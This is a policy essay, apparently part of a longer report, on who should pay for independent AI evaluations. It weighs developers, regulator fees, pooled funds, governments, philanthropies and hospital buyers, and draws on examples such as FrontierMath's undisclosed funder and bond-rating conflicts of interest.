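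The same interviewee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent coverage, apparently because companies fear embarrassment. Interviewees attributed some gaps to a shortage of research staff and of reliable methods, particularly for privacy and labour conditions. Only 15 of the 186 developer reports covered labour.

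These explanations come from ten interviews, and the study recorded whether developers reported anything, not how good their evaluations were. It also excluded joint tests with bodies such as METR and the UK institute, though those tests mostly cover other risks. Still, some of the apparent lack of spending on evaluation is due to developers' unwillingness to disclose figures they already have.

### What each payer spends

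Developers probably spend the most, but they don't appear to publish how much. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a market in which frontier companies choose and pay for their own evaluators. An Illinois law, SB 315, may soon add to their spending. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the law requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on catastrophic risks. The audit needn't include new tests of medical or legal advice.

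Data vendors such as Mercor pay for tests as advertising. If the 200 tasks that Mercor later added to its APEX benchmark cost as much as the first 200, Mercor has spent over $1 million on the benchmark.

Philanthropic grants can be smaller than that and still pay for work a government needs. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations from entrepreneurs, gave Apart Research $200,000 for a six-month project testing whether AI models manipulate people. The EU AI Office needed the results before its enforcement powers took effect in August. Founders Pledge also paid for evaluations by another research group, FAR.AI, for the AI Office's consortium on manipulation. At the medical test's price of $1,500 a case, $200,000 would pay for writing and reviewing about 133 cases, with nothing left for staff.

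Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, but it is arguing for a different source of money. An unsigned newsletter, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, gives an example from tax filings. Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. American charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so one low year doesn't show that funding has ended. The newsletter's larger figures warrant caution because it gives $336 million first as one foundation's spending on AI safety since 2017, then as its spending on all causes since 2011.

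Government budgets are easier to check. In October 2025 the UK's science department, DSIT (2025), planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30. A year later, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million, or $161 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury didn't say how many years the money had to cover. If spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28, it would raise the annual budget by two-thirds, to £100 million. These figures all cover research as well as testing.

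The US equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which received $55 million for its AI work, including CAISI's share, according to members of Congress in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026).

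The administration wants to increase CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The same request would cut NIST's total funding for laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House committee approved a bill that would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, which he then withdrew. He told the committee that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs.

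| Payer | Latest figure | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | no published total | internal tests and hired evaluators |
| Mercor | over $500,000 for the first APEX | 200 professional tasks |
| Founders Pledge | $200,000 to Apart Research | six months of manipulation tests for the EU AI Office |
| UK AI Security Institute | £60 million planned for 2026/27, plus £120 million over an unstated period | testing and research |
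| US CAISI | $10–11 million for fiscal 2026 | testing, research and standards |

Building one $2 million test would take nearly a fifth of CAISI's yearly budget but only about 2.5% of the British institute's. But neither institute is an obvious buyer for the medical test. NIST's plans for CAISI emphasise cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and Chinese models, and the British package also emphasises security.

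Health funders' spending on evaluations is harder to estimate, because money for testing medical AI tends to be part of larger research budgets or missing altogether. The nearest published total covers AI for development, mostly in poorer countries. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) estimates dedicated funding at $350 million to $600 million a year, concentrated in about a dozen institutions. It identifies none that makes independent evaluation a binding condition of a grant, though some may pay for evaluations without requiring them. Setting aside 1% of this funding would provide $3.5 million to $6 million a year, enough to build two or three tests the size of the medical one.

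### FrontierMath's undisclosed funder

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard maths problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch published a paper about it in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI's funding. It acknowledged OpenAI's support around 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%.

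Epoch said in January 2025 that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to about 50, which Epoch planned to hold back. Epoch's contract had stopped it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and had not told them which one. It called this a mistake and said it should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors.

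OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. There is no public evidence that it broke the promise. But a developer that can read a test learns what kinds of problems to prepare for, which gives it an advantage over competitors that haven't seen it.

For about six weeks, anyone mapping funders from public documents would have counted FrontierMath as independent. The map of 519 evaluations may contain similar mistakes, and the people who wrote the test items may not know about them either. It would have cost nothing to add two sentences naming the funder and stating who could see the answers.

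### Signs of underinvestment

Nobody has measured whether spending another dollar on evaluations would improve decisions by more than a dollar's worth, so the evidence has to come from looking at which evaluations are missing.

Some subjects get less attention than others. Leicht's *The AI Eval Political Economy* argues that safety tests depend on grants and state contracts, while commercial buyers want "assurance", meaning checks on a narrower set of abilities and risks that affect their business. The post dates from when OpenAI's o1 model was new, but current government budgets fit its description. A test of medical advice for the public may get money from neither source, because it isn't a national security matter and the patients who would benefit aren't the developer's main customers.

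A subject may go untested for reasons other than a lack of money, though. Builders may not have a reliable method yet, as with privacy, or no decision may depend on the answer. Leicht also worries that the existing money goes to the wrong tests, because alarming discoveries about what a model can do attract the media and even suit developers who want to look advanced. If he's right, a bigger budget could just fund more of those tests.

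People also keep using saturated tests. *Evaluation Cards* cites a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of maths problems. But reporting an old score is free, so it doesn't show that a new test would be worth its price. Stronger evidence would be a case where a hospital chose between two products using a test that couldn't tell them apart, and a better test would have changed its choice.

None of the published benchmark budgets covered an outcome study, while developers run many tests that produce only a score. A hospital deciding whether to give patients a chatbot would probably learn more from one study of what patients do with it than from another thousand benchmark questions.

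*Evaluation Cards* found that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the recommended documentation, and that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test. Recording a model's settings takes minutes, so these gaps are evidence of carelessness or reluctance to be checked more than of a shortage of money.

### What a developer's revenue can and cannot show

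Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. A $2 million test would be about 0.01% of that, or roughly 16 minutes of revenue. CAISI's annual budget equals less than an hour and a half of revenue. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, but $2 million would have increased it by less than 0.4%.

The comparison shows that a leading developer could almost certainly afford a validated medical test. That alone doesn't mean it should buy one, since Anthropic's quarterly revenue would pay for 8,500 such tests and nobody thinks it should buy them all. The comparison also doesn't show how much the company already spends on evaluations, because developers don't publish that figure.

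Lack of access may be a bigger obstacle than lack of money, because a grant won't get outside evaluators into developers' live internal systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* observes that most of them have had no access to those systems.

The value of the decision is a better guide than revenue. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot about new symptoms and 5% of them, or 50,000, have an emergency. Suppose also that each emergency it misses costs society $100,000 on average, a guess that allows for the many patients who would come to no harm. If the $1.87 million medical test has a 10% chance of leading the developer to fix a fault, it breaks even when the fix is worth

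$1.87 million ÷ 0.10 = $18.7 million

which is 187 fewer missed emergencies in a year. The fix would have to lower the miss rate by less than 0.4 percentage points. That seems a modest hope, given that the chatbot in the triage study missed about a sixth of the emergencies even after the researchers added the easier ones.

The calculation changes if other good tests already exist. Another test might then have only a 1% chance of leading to a fix, and to justify the test's cost, that fix would have to prevent 1,870 missed emergencies and lower the miss rate by 3.7 points. A long list of existing benchmarks can therefore be an argument against paying for another, even when each test costs little compared with the harm it might prevent.

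An outcome study also has to prevent enough harm to justify its cost, and it has less time to do so. At the upper estimate of $2.3 million, and with the same 10% chance of leading to a fix, the smaller trial of patient harm would justify its cost only if the fix prevented 230 missed emergencies. If the trial took a year and the developer replaced the model after 18 months, the fix would have only six months to prevent them. It would then have to cut the miss rate by about 0.9 percentage points, unless the improvement carried over to the next model.

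## Should AI developers pay, and can the tests stay independent?

Developers should probably pay for most high-stakes testing of their products, but they shouldn't choose the testers. A developer that picks its tester, agrees the scope and edits the report can influence the result through each of these steps, as well as through payment. A shared fund that collected the money and assigned the testers would remove much of that influence. At 2026 levels of capital spending, it could also raise far more than the medical, legal and financial tests would cost. For now, developers still hire the testers, and most of the money they have promised would pay for checking models rather than building new tests.

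### The case for charging developers

A company that sells a medical chatbot decides how it behaves and when to release it. If the chatbot misses emergencies, patients suffer most of the harm while the company keeps the revenue. Charging the company for testing adds some of the testing cost to the chatbot's price, so its customers pay instead of taxpayers who may never use it. If a million people use the chatbot, the $1.87 million medical test costs only $1.87 per user. Drug companies already pay for the trials of their own medicines, and few people think the public should pay instead.

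Developers also control things that outside money can't buy, such as unreleased models, records of real conversations and advance notice that a model is about to change. A charity could pay for an excellent test and then find that the developer had replaced the model before the results came out. The largest developers can also easily afford these tests, since the medical test costs about 15 minutes of Anthropic's revenue.

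A flat charge of $1.87 million could stop a start-up from offering a legal assistant, and a university that gives its model away has no revenue to tax. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that expensive assessments could exclude smaller firms, although her own company sells assessments. A charge that rises with revenue or computing costs would avoid most of this problem. But a small company's chatbot can still miss meningitis, so it should undergo the same test even if the company pays less.

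### What happens when the tested party chooses

Bond ratings provide unusually clear evidence on who should pay for evaluations. Moody's, which rates how likely borrowers are to repay, began charging them for its ratings in 1970, while its rival Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while only Moody's charged borrowers. After Standard & Poor's began charging borrowers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was concentrated among bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit, where the agency had most to gain from being generous.

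The study can't show which agency was right before 1974. Moody's might have been accurate and Standard & Poor's too harsh. But the pattern is hard to explain unless payment affected the ratings.

Evidence from financial auditing is more mixed. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, but one scandal can't show how often fees corrupt auditors. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated profits at companies that paid their auditors more for non-audit services. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) studied financially distressed companies and found that auditors who earned more from non-audit services were no less likely to warn that a company might fail. The paper suggests that fear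 of lawsuits and of losing their reputation kept auditors honest.

AI evaluators have less to fear from their mistakes than financial auditors do. Investors can sue an auditor who approves false accounts, and a bankruptcy makes the mistake public. A patient who waited too long to see a doctor because of a chatbot's advice may never learn that an evaluator had approved that advice.

The most useful experiment involved pollution inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The regulator randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Other inspectors repeated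 some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they inspected then cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of repeat measurements. An AI scheme that copied only the central payment might therefore get a much smaller improvement.

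Repeating an AI evaluation is affordable. If a second team reran the 500 medical cases and doctors spent 15 minutes grading each answer, the doctors' time would cost $18,750 at $150 an hour. Rechecking a random tenth of the cases would cost under $2,000.

### Direct contracts

Under a direct contract, a developer chooses an evaluator, the two agree on what to test, and the developer provides access and pays. The developer may have the right to remove material from the report before publication. This arrangement is the quickest to set up because nobody else has to agree to it.

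Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

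A rule against financial dependence favours large firms. A $2 million contract would barely affect Accenture's revenue but might pay most of the staff at a small non-profit. But large firms have other interests to protect. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell AI services to businesses, which resembles the consulting work that compromised Arthur Andersen. Readers of Accenture's findings would need to know how much that partnership is worth.

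Refusing the money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent either. METR says it takes no funding from leading developers, but *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people still consider it too close to them. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face is married to a researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation, though METR's spokesperson said the appointment came after the investigation had finished. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR. Few people have the right skills, and many of them learned those skills at the companies they would be testing.

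Access gives developers further influence. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined from inside the company how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers when a finding depended on removed material. That is much better than silent editing, but outsiders have to trust METR that the evidence supports the conclusions.

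Readers of an evaluation report often can't tell how the evaluators were selected and paid. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on how much context they gave. On evaluator selection and pay, the reports averaged 0.15 out of 2. Only three scored above zero, all written by developers, and the seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and the UK institute all scored zero. A low score means that readers can't check for a conflict of interest, not that one existed. Disclosing the arrangement would take a paragraph per report.

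Direct contracts can also drive down quality. An evaluator who has doctors grade the answers to the medical test has to charge at least $18,750 more per model than one who uses an automated grader, and a developer may prefer the cheaper bid for reasons besides price. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a technology auditor argues that proper rules would stop competitors from undercutting careful auditors. He has an interest in the outcome, but the argument is sound, because careful evaluators will lose contracts unless customers can see the difference in quality.

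### Fees set by a regulator

A regulator can take money from companies without letting them choose their examiner. US drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992. Every five years the agency negotiates review targets and funding with the industry, and Congress then has to renew the programme. Under a set formula, about a fifth of the fee total comes from applications and the rest from annual charges on drugs on the market.

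For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the FDA charged drug companies about $4.68 million for an application that included clinical data and about $442,000 a year for each marketed product. The FDA's own reviewers evaluate the application, and the company can't choose more lenient ones. The company pays the same fee whether the agency approves or rejects the drug.

Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005), in *Industry funding of the FDA*, found that approval times fell by more than they would have without the fee programme. The share of approved drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons didn't change significantly. But withdrawals are rare, so this comparison could easily miss a modest decline in safety.

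The fee agreements commit the FDA to finishing most reviews by set dates. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, compared with drugs approved at other times. Few drugs were withdrawn, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 1.3 to about 28, and FDA staff disputed the underlying data. If the result is right, the deadline caused the problem, and an agency funded by taxes could have accepted the same deadline.

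Fees can also affect an agency in ways these studies don't measure. Fees pay for well over half of the FDA's work on human drugs, so the agency needs the industry's cooperation each time the fee programme comes up for renewal. No single company can threaten to take its business elsewhere, but companies can jointly press for priorities that suit them, such as speed.

An AI regulator could charge much less than the FDA. Suppose it maintained ten tests, each the size of the medical one. Replacing half the cases every year would cost about $516,000 per test, and two permanent staff per test, at $200,000 each, would raise the total to $916,000. If developers submitted 20 models a year for all ten tests, the fee would be about $460,000 per model, a tenth of the drug application fee. With five models, it would be $1.8 million. A regulator that relied on application fees alone would run short whenever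 releases slowed, which may be why drug companies pay mostly through annual charges.

The main obstacle is that someone must first create the regulator. The FDA already had the power to keep a drug off the market when Congress introduced the fees, and companies were glad to pay for quicker decisions. AI developers can mostly release a chatbot without asking anyone, so they would be paying for a new review that delays their releases.

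### A fund that chooses the testers

Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed a third design in a 2025 article for Tech Policy Press. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and the developers would have to give them access. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that each top company would pay about $10 million to $50 million a year, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion.

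Those figures are already out of date. The table applies the same percentage to the forecasts that three large companies gave investors in early 2026. The last column divides each contribution by the $1.87 million cost of building the medical test.

| Company | Forecast capital spending, 2026 | 0.05% of it | Medical tests it would build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $200 billion | $100 million | 54 |
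| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $88–93 million | 47–50 |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $58–68 million | 31–36 |
| **Total** | **$490–520 billion** | **$245–260 million** | **131–139** |

These are upper limits, because capital spending also covers things like Amazon's warehouses. Still, the three companies together could raise about $250 million a year. Twenty tests in medicine, law and finance would cost about $37 million to build and $18 million a year to maintain, if each cost as much as the medical one. A $2.3 million outcome trial for each test every year would add $46 million a year, which would still leave most of the fund unspent.

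Koivula and Tlaie had broader and more expensive assessments in mind, including tests for severe risks such as help with weapons. They also liked that the fund would grow automatically with AI development. But capital spending can double without doubling the number of tests worth running. A fund with more money than good projects might pay for weak ones, so it would make more sense to set a budget first and then divide the cost among the companies.

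Capital spending is also an awkward basis for dividing the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so they would pay little, while Google would pay for data centres whose capacity it rents to competitors. A charge on all computing, bought or rented, would be fairer. The charge could also be based on revenue. At its third-quarter pace of $17 billion, Anthropic would have revenue of $68 billion a year, and a 0.05% charge would raise $34 million, enough to build 18 medical tests.

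#### Companies that stay out

If the fund is voluntary, every member has a reason to leave. Meta could save around $63 million a year by leaving, and the other two companies in the table would provide about $190 million, enough for all 20 tests and their trials. Meta could still use the published methods to improve its models.

The fund could respond by testing only its members' models. That would make membership more attractive to companies with good products, but it would leave patients with no information about other models, which may well include the worst. It would be better to test nonmembers' models too. Anyone can put 500 questions to a public chatbot, so the fund wouldn't need the company's permission unless the chatbot's terms of use forbade testing. The fund couldn't test unreleased models or internal systems this way, and only a law or a condition in a government contract could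 compel access to them.

Compulsory membership would solve the problem more directly. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and wanted something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation funded by fees from US stockbrokers, who generally have to join before they can deal with the public. A voluntary AI body would be funded the same way, but developers could avoid paying by not joining.

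#### Antitrust law

Competitors who pool money and agree on testing standards may break competition law. They could use the fund to hold down what evaluators earn, or write standards that a large company meets easily and a new rival can't afford. They could also end up discussing release dates at meetings about tests. Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent non-profit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. The AI Safety Fund, an earlier and smaller pool of company and charitable money, began in a similar way under the Meridian Institute.

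An outside administrator reduces the risk, as long as the companies don't make its decisions. US law also limits the damages that courts can award against bodies that set standards openly, but this limit doesn't cover the companies taking part. Prosecutors would probably have little interest in a fund that kept each member's data separate, paid market rates and admitted any developer on the same terms.

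#### Who governs the fund

A fund can have the same conflict of interest as a direct contract if the developers appoint its directors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, should bring the founders together and supply the first money. That is a practical way to start, but the forum shouldn't then choose the people who select the testers. Contributions should also be fixed for several years in advance, because a company that can withdraw after a bad result has nearly as much power over the fund as it would over its own contractor.

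The proposal includes other safeguards. The fund would set minimum qualifications for assessors and approve a range of methods. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. Assessors would have to stop working with a company after a set period, as auditors of listed companies in Britain must.

Rotation could be hard because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, few organisations can assess leading models rigorously and securely. With four qualified evaluators and a two-year limit, a developer would return to its first evaluator after eight years, and evaluators would have to learn a new company's systems at each change. Assigning evaluators at random for each test, as in Gujarat, would prevent a developer from choosing a friendly one without forcing out experienced evaluators.

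The credit rating industry shows how hard it can be to stop companies from choosing who evaluates them. In 2010 Congress told the US securities regulator to study a system in which a board would assign agencies to rate certain complex bonds. The regulator published its study in 2012 but did not create the board. AI developers have had less time to get used to choosing their evaluators, so changing the system may be easier now than in ten years.

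### What developers have promised

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, leaves the choice with the developers. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers each company should have: controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three. The accord creates no legal duties, but President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

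SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by December 31, 2026", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

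Oddly, the companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will check. An auditor could help write the standards, but would then be judging its own advice. Desai gives nearly the same example of a conflict of interest, and points out that the accord doesn't say who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. One company could hire a demanding evaluator with full access while another hired a firm just to read its policies, and both would have kept the promise.

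The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, as well as doing their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already passed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one.

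The second exception is sensible for a company that has made an honest effort, but it weakens the rule when evaluators are in short supply. The developer appoints the evaluator, and the code doesn't set up a common fund to pay for the work. It does call for developers to give some outside evaluators free access to their models after release, which lowers the cost of research that developers haven't commissioned.

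Neither the accord nor the code would pay for the medical test. The accord emphasises cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other people's systems. The code focuses on similar dangers, plus loss of control and large-scale manipulation. A chatbot that tells someone with meningitis to wait 48 hours could satisfy both. Illinois's new audit requirement has the same gap.

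### Who pays to build the tests

Hiring an auditor doesn't necessarily produce a new test. The Frontier Model Forum describes three jobs for outside assessors. They can confirm a developer's own results, for example by repeating its tests or reviewing its methods. They can apply their own tests. Or they can design tests for the developer's internal use when its staff lack the expertise. The first job needs no new test items, and the third may produce items that nobody else sees.

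The accord requires only that an outsider assess whether a company's controls work, so the cheapest way to comply is to have the outsider confirm what the company already does. That has some value, but an auditor who perfectly repeats a medical test covering only asthma and diabetes will learn nothing about how the AI handles strokes.

Drug user fees have the same limitation. They pay for the FDA to review evidence, while companies pay separately to gather it. An AI regulator that copied only the fees would be able to pay its reviewers well but would have few good tests for them to review. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

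An evaluator could build a test with its own money and recover the cost from its customers. If all six companies in the accord bought the medical test, each would owe about $311,000 for construction and $153,000 a year for upkeep, plus the cost of running it. If only one did, it would owe the full $1.87 million for construction, and it would probably choose an evaluator that used an existing test instead. Few evaluators will take that risk without a promise that several developers will buy the results.

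Developers sometimes pay for new tests directly. OpenAI did this with FrontierMath, but it owned most of the problems and could see nearly all the answers. A pooled fund could avoid this by owning the test items and keeping them from its members. It should also reserve part of its budget for building and renewing tests, because developers facing a release date will always want to spend the money on assessing their next model. If the fund had $250 million a year, 15% would be enough to build all 20 tests in the first year, and half that amount would maintain them afterwards.

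## Should governments, philanthropies or buyers pay?

A pooled fund of developers' money doesn't exist yet, and it wouldn't suit every test. Developers have little reason to pay for a test that no customer wants, and a private fund can't easily handle classified information. The case for government funding is strongest for these two kinds of test. Philanthropies are well placed to fund a first outcome study, and buyers such as hospitals should pay for local checks and part of the upkeep.

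### Governments

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants the US government to commission tests that the market neglects. Its *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs* (2025) argues that companies favour benchmarks that improve their products and academics favour ones they can publish. Neither group has much reason to test whether AI could make the electricity grid more resilient or would escalate an international crisis. Civil servants understand such problems, and a government's endorsement could persuade developers to take a new test seriously.

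The proposed office, TELOS, would start as a 12-month pilot inside an agency such as NIST. About ten programme managers would help choose five challenges in the first three months, then pay outside experts to build an evaluation for each. One evaluation might test how well AI can predict from early data whether a drug will succeed in a phase III trial. That would require a large dataset of past trials, which no single company has a reason to assemble.

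The pilot would cost $50 million, or five times CAISI's annual budget. Half would pay for five evaluations at $5 million each, and half for staff, workshops and expert advice. To show that good tests are expensive, IFP cites TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that took 3,000 hours of work, worth nearly $1 million. That comes to more than $300 an hour, well above the highest rate Mercor advertises for doctors. At $150 an hour, the same work would cost $450,000.

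Still, $5 million would be a fair price for a test with strong evidence behind it, since it would more than cover the 500-case medical test and a trial of patient harm, which together cost $2.3 million to $4.2 million. But IFP would judge the pilot by whether it commissioned five evaluations, whether leading developers used them, and whether research on the chosen problems advanced. The pilot could meet all three criteria without any evidence that its tests' scores predict real results. The schedule also leaves only nine months to build a test, while the bar examiners can take three years to produce a question.

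The ARC Prize Foundation's *Benchmarks Matter* also supports a larger role for government. It recommends that the US government lead in setting international AI standards, create a benchmarking hub in NIST or another agency, and work with outside benchmark organisations. The foundation runs a reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI, so it could benefit from its own advice. But the hub would maintain a set of important benchmarks, which a one-year pilot can't guarantee.

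The main objection to public funding is that it depends on politics. Congress gave the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) $345 million for fiscal 2026. *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026) reports that by late July the agency had spent less than $15 million on grants and hadn't issued a new one for over a year. In October, AHRQ (2026) announced a prize competition for AI in healthcare evidence and data. A team that relied on the agency to renew its test cases every year would have struggled to fund that work, even though Congress had provided the money.

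Unstable budgets are a stronger argument against governments maintaining tests than against governments building them. A government that can't promise next year's money can still pay to build a test if somebody else agrees to maintain it. Slow procurement is harder to avoid. IFP wants TELOS to hire outside experts without the usual rigid rules, but an office inside an existing agency may not get that freedom.

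### Which tests governments should build

Paying for a test doesn't mean building it. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, describe four ways to develop one:

- **A government AI institute builds it.** The institute can use classified information and is independent of developers, but this is expensive and does little to help outside evaluators grow.
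- **The institute hires experts to build it jointly.** This adds specialist knowledge, at the cost of more coordination.
- **A government or company gives grants to outside groups.** They can try unusual methods and repeat each other's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
- **The AI developer builds it.** The developer has the skills and full access to the model, along with an obvious conflict of interest.

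The memo lists eight criteria for choosing between these routes, though it says there are nine. The table applies them to two tests. One measures whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The other checks AI-written discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctor what happened in hospital and what to do now.

| Criterion | Biological weapons test | Discharge summary test |
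|---|---|---|
| Subject expertise | Rare, and partly in government | Common in hospitals |
| Sensitive information | Possibly classified | Private patient records |
| Urgency | High if no good test exists | High if hospitals already use the tool |
| Incentive to prevent harm | Weak for developers, since the public would suffer most of the harm | Mixed for hospitals, which want safe summaries but also want to save time |
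| Access to the model | Deep, for the most demanding tests | Ordinary use of the product |
| Development cost | Low for a simple study, higher for deep testing | Low if hospitals supply the records |
| Skill in testing methods | Getting a model to reveal what it can do | Writing clear rubrics |
| Ease of checking the test | Hard if the details are secret | Easy for another doctor with the record |

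Thurnherr and colleagues think a government should build biological tests that need classified information and deep access to the model. For tests that measure only whether a model makes public knowledge easier to use, they would have governments fund several outside groups, and perhaps require developers to build tests that others can verify. They also warn against exaggerating how often such work needs a security clearance.

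For discharge summaries, the criteria favour an outside group working with several hospitals. Nothing is classified, the experts are easy to find, and a developer's own test would be hard to trust. Government money could help start the work, but hospitals and developers both have commercial reasons to pay for it.

The memo doesn't weight its criteria, so two officials could apply them and disagree. A useful ninth criterion would be how well a result transfers from one user to another. The warning from a biological weapons test applies to everyone, but a summary that suits one hospital's records may leave out what another hospital's doctors need.

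### Philanthropies

A foundation can act early and accept a high risk of failure because it doesn't need voters or customers to approve a test. Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation have committed $60 million over three years to evaluate health AI in low- and middle-income countries, according to Wellcome's *EVAH*. The findings will be free for anyone to read.

This programme pays for the outcome studies missing from benchmark budgets. EVAH's *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers up to $1 million for studies lasting three to 12 months that examine how a tool works in practice, and up to $3 million for studies lasting 12 to 24 months that measure its effects on health and care. If every grant were $3 million, the programme could fund 20 studies.

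But the same few foundations often decide what gets tested, and any gap in their priorities affects everyone. This call excludes tools that patients use directly, which means a trial of the symptom chatbot wouldn't qualify. It also requires evidence that a tool is already accurate, so somebody else has to pay for the earlier tests.

Test cases also keep going out of date after a grant ends. Replacing half the medical test's cases every year costs about $516,000. To cover this permanently by spending 4% of an endowment each year, a foundation would have to set aside $12.9 million, enough to build nearly seven new tests.

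A foundation could instead hold back part of its grant until hospitals or developers agree to pay for upkeep. If nobody agrees, the test may not be worth keeping. But some users might refuse only because they hope others will pay, so the foundation should ask them before building the test, while it can still threaten not to.

### Buyers

Hospitals know which patients they treat and how their doctors will use an AI tool. They also bear some of the losses when it fails, through extra treatment and legal claims. Similarly, a law firm knows which contracts it reviews, and a judge may punish it for citing a case that an AI system invented. Buyers can therefore define the context of use better than a developer can, and they have a reason to want an accurate score.

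Many hospitals already do some testing. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026) report in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* that 61% of US hospitals using AI had checked its accuracy on their own data, while 44% had checked it for bias. The figures come from a study of 2,425 hospitals that answered a 2023 survey, and they don't measure how good the checks were.

#### What local testing costs

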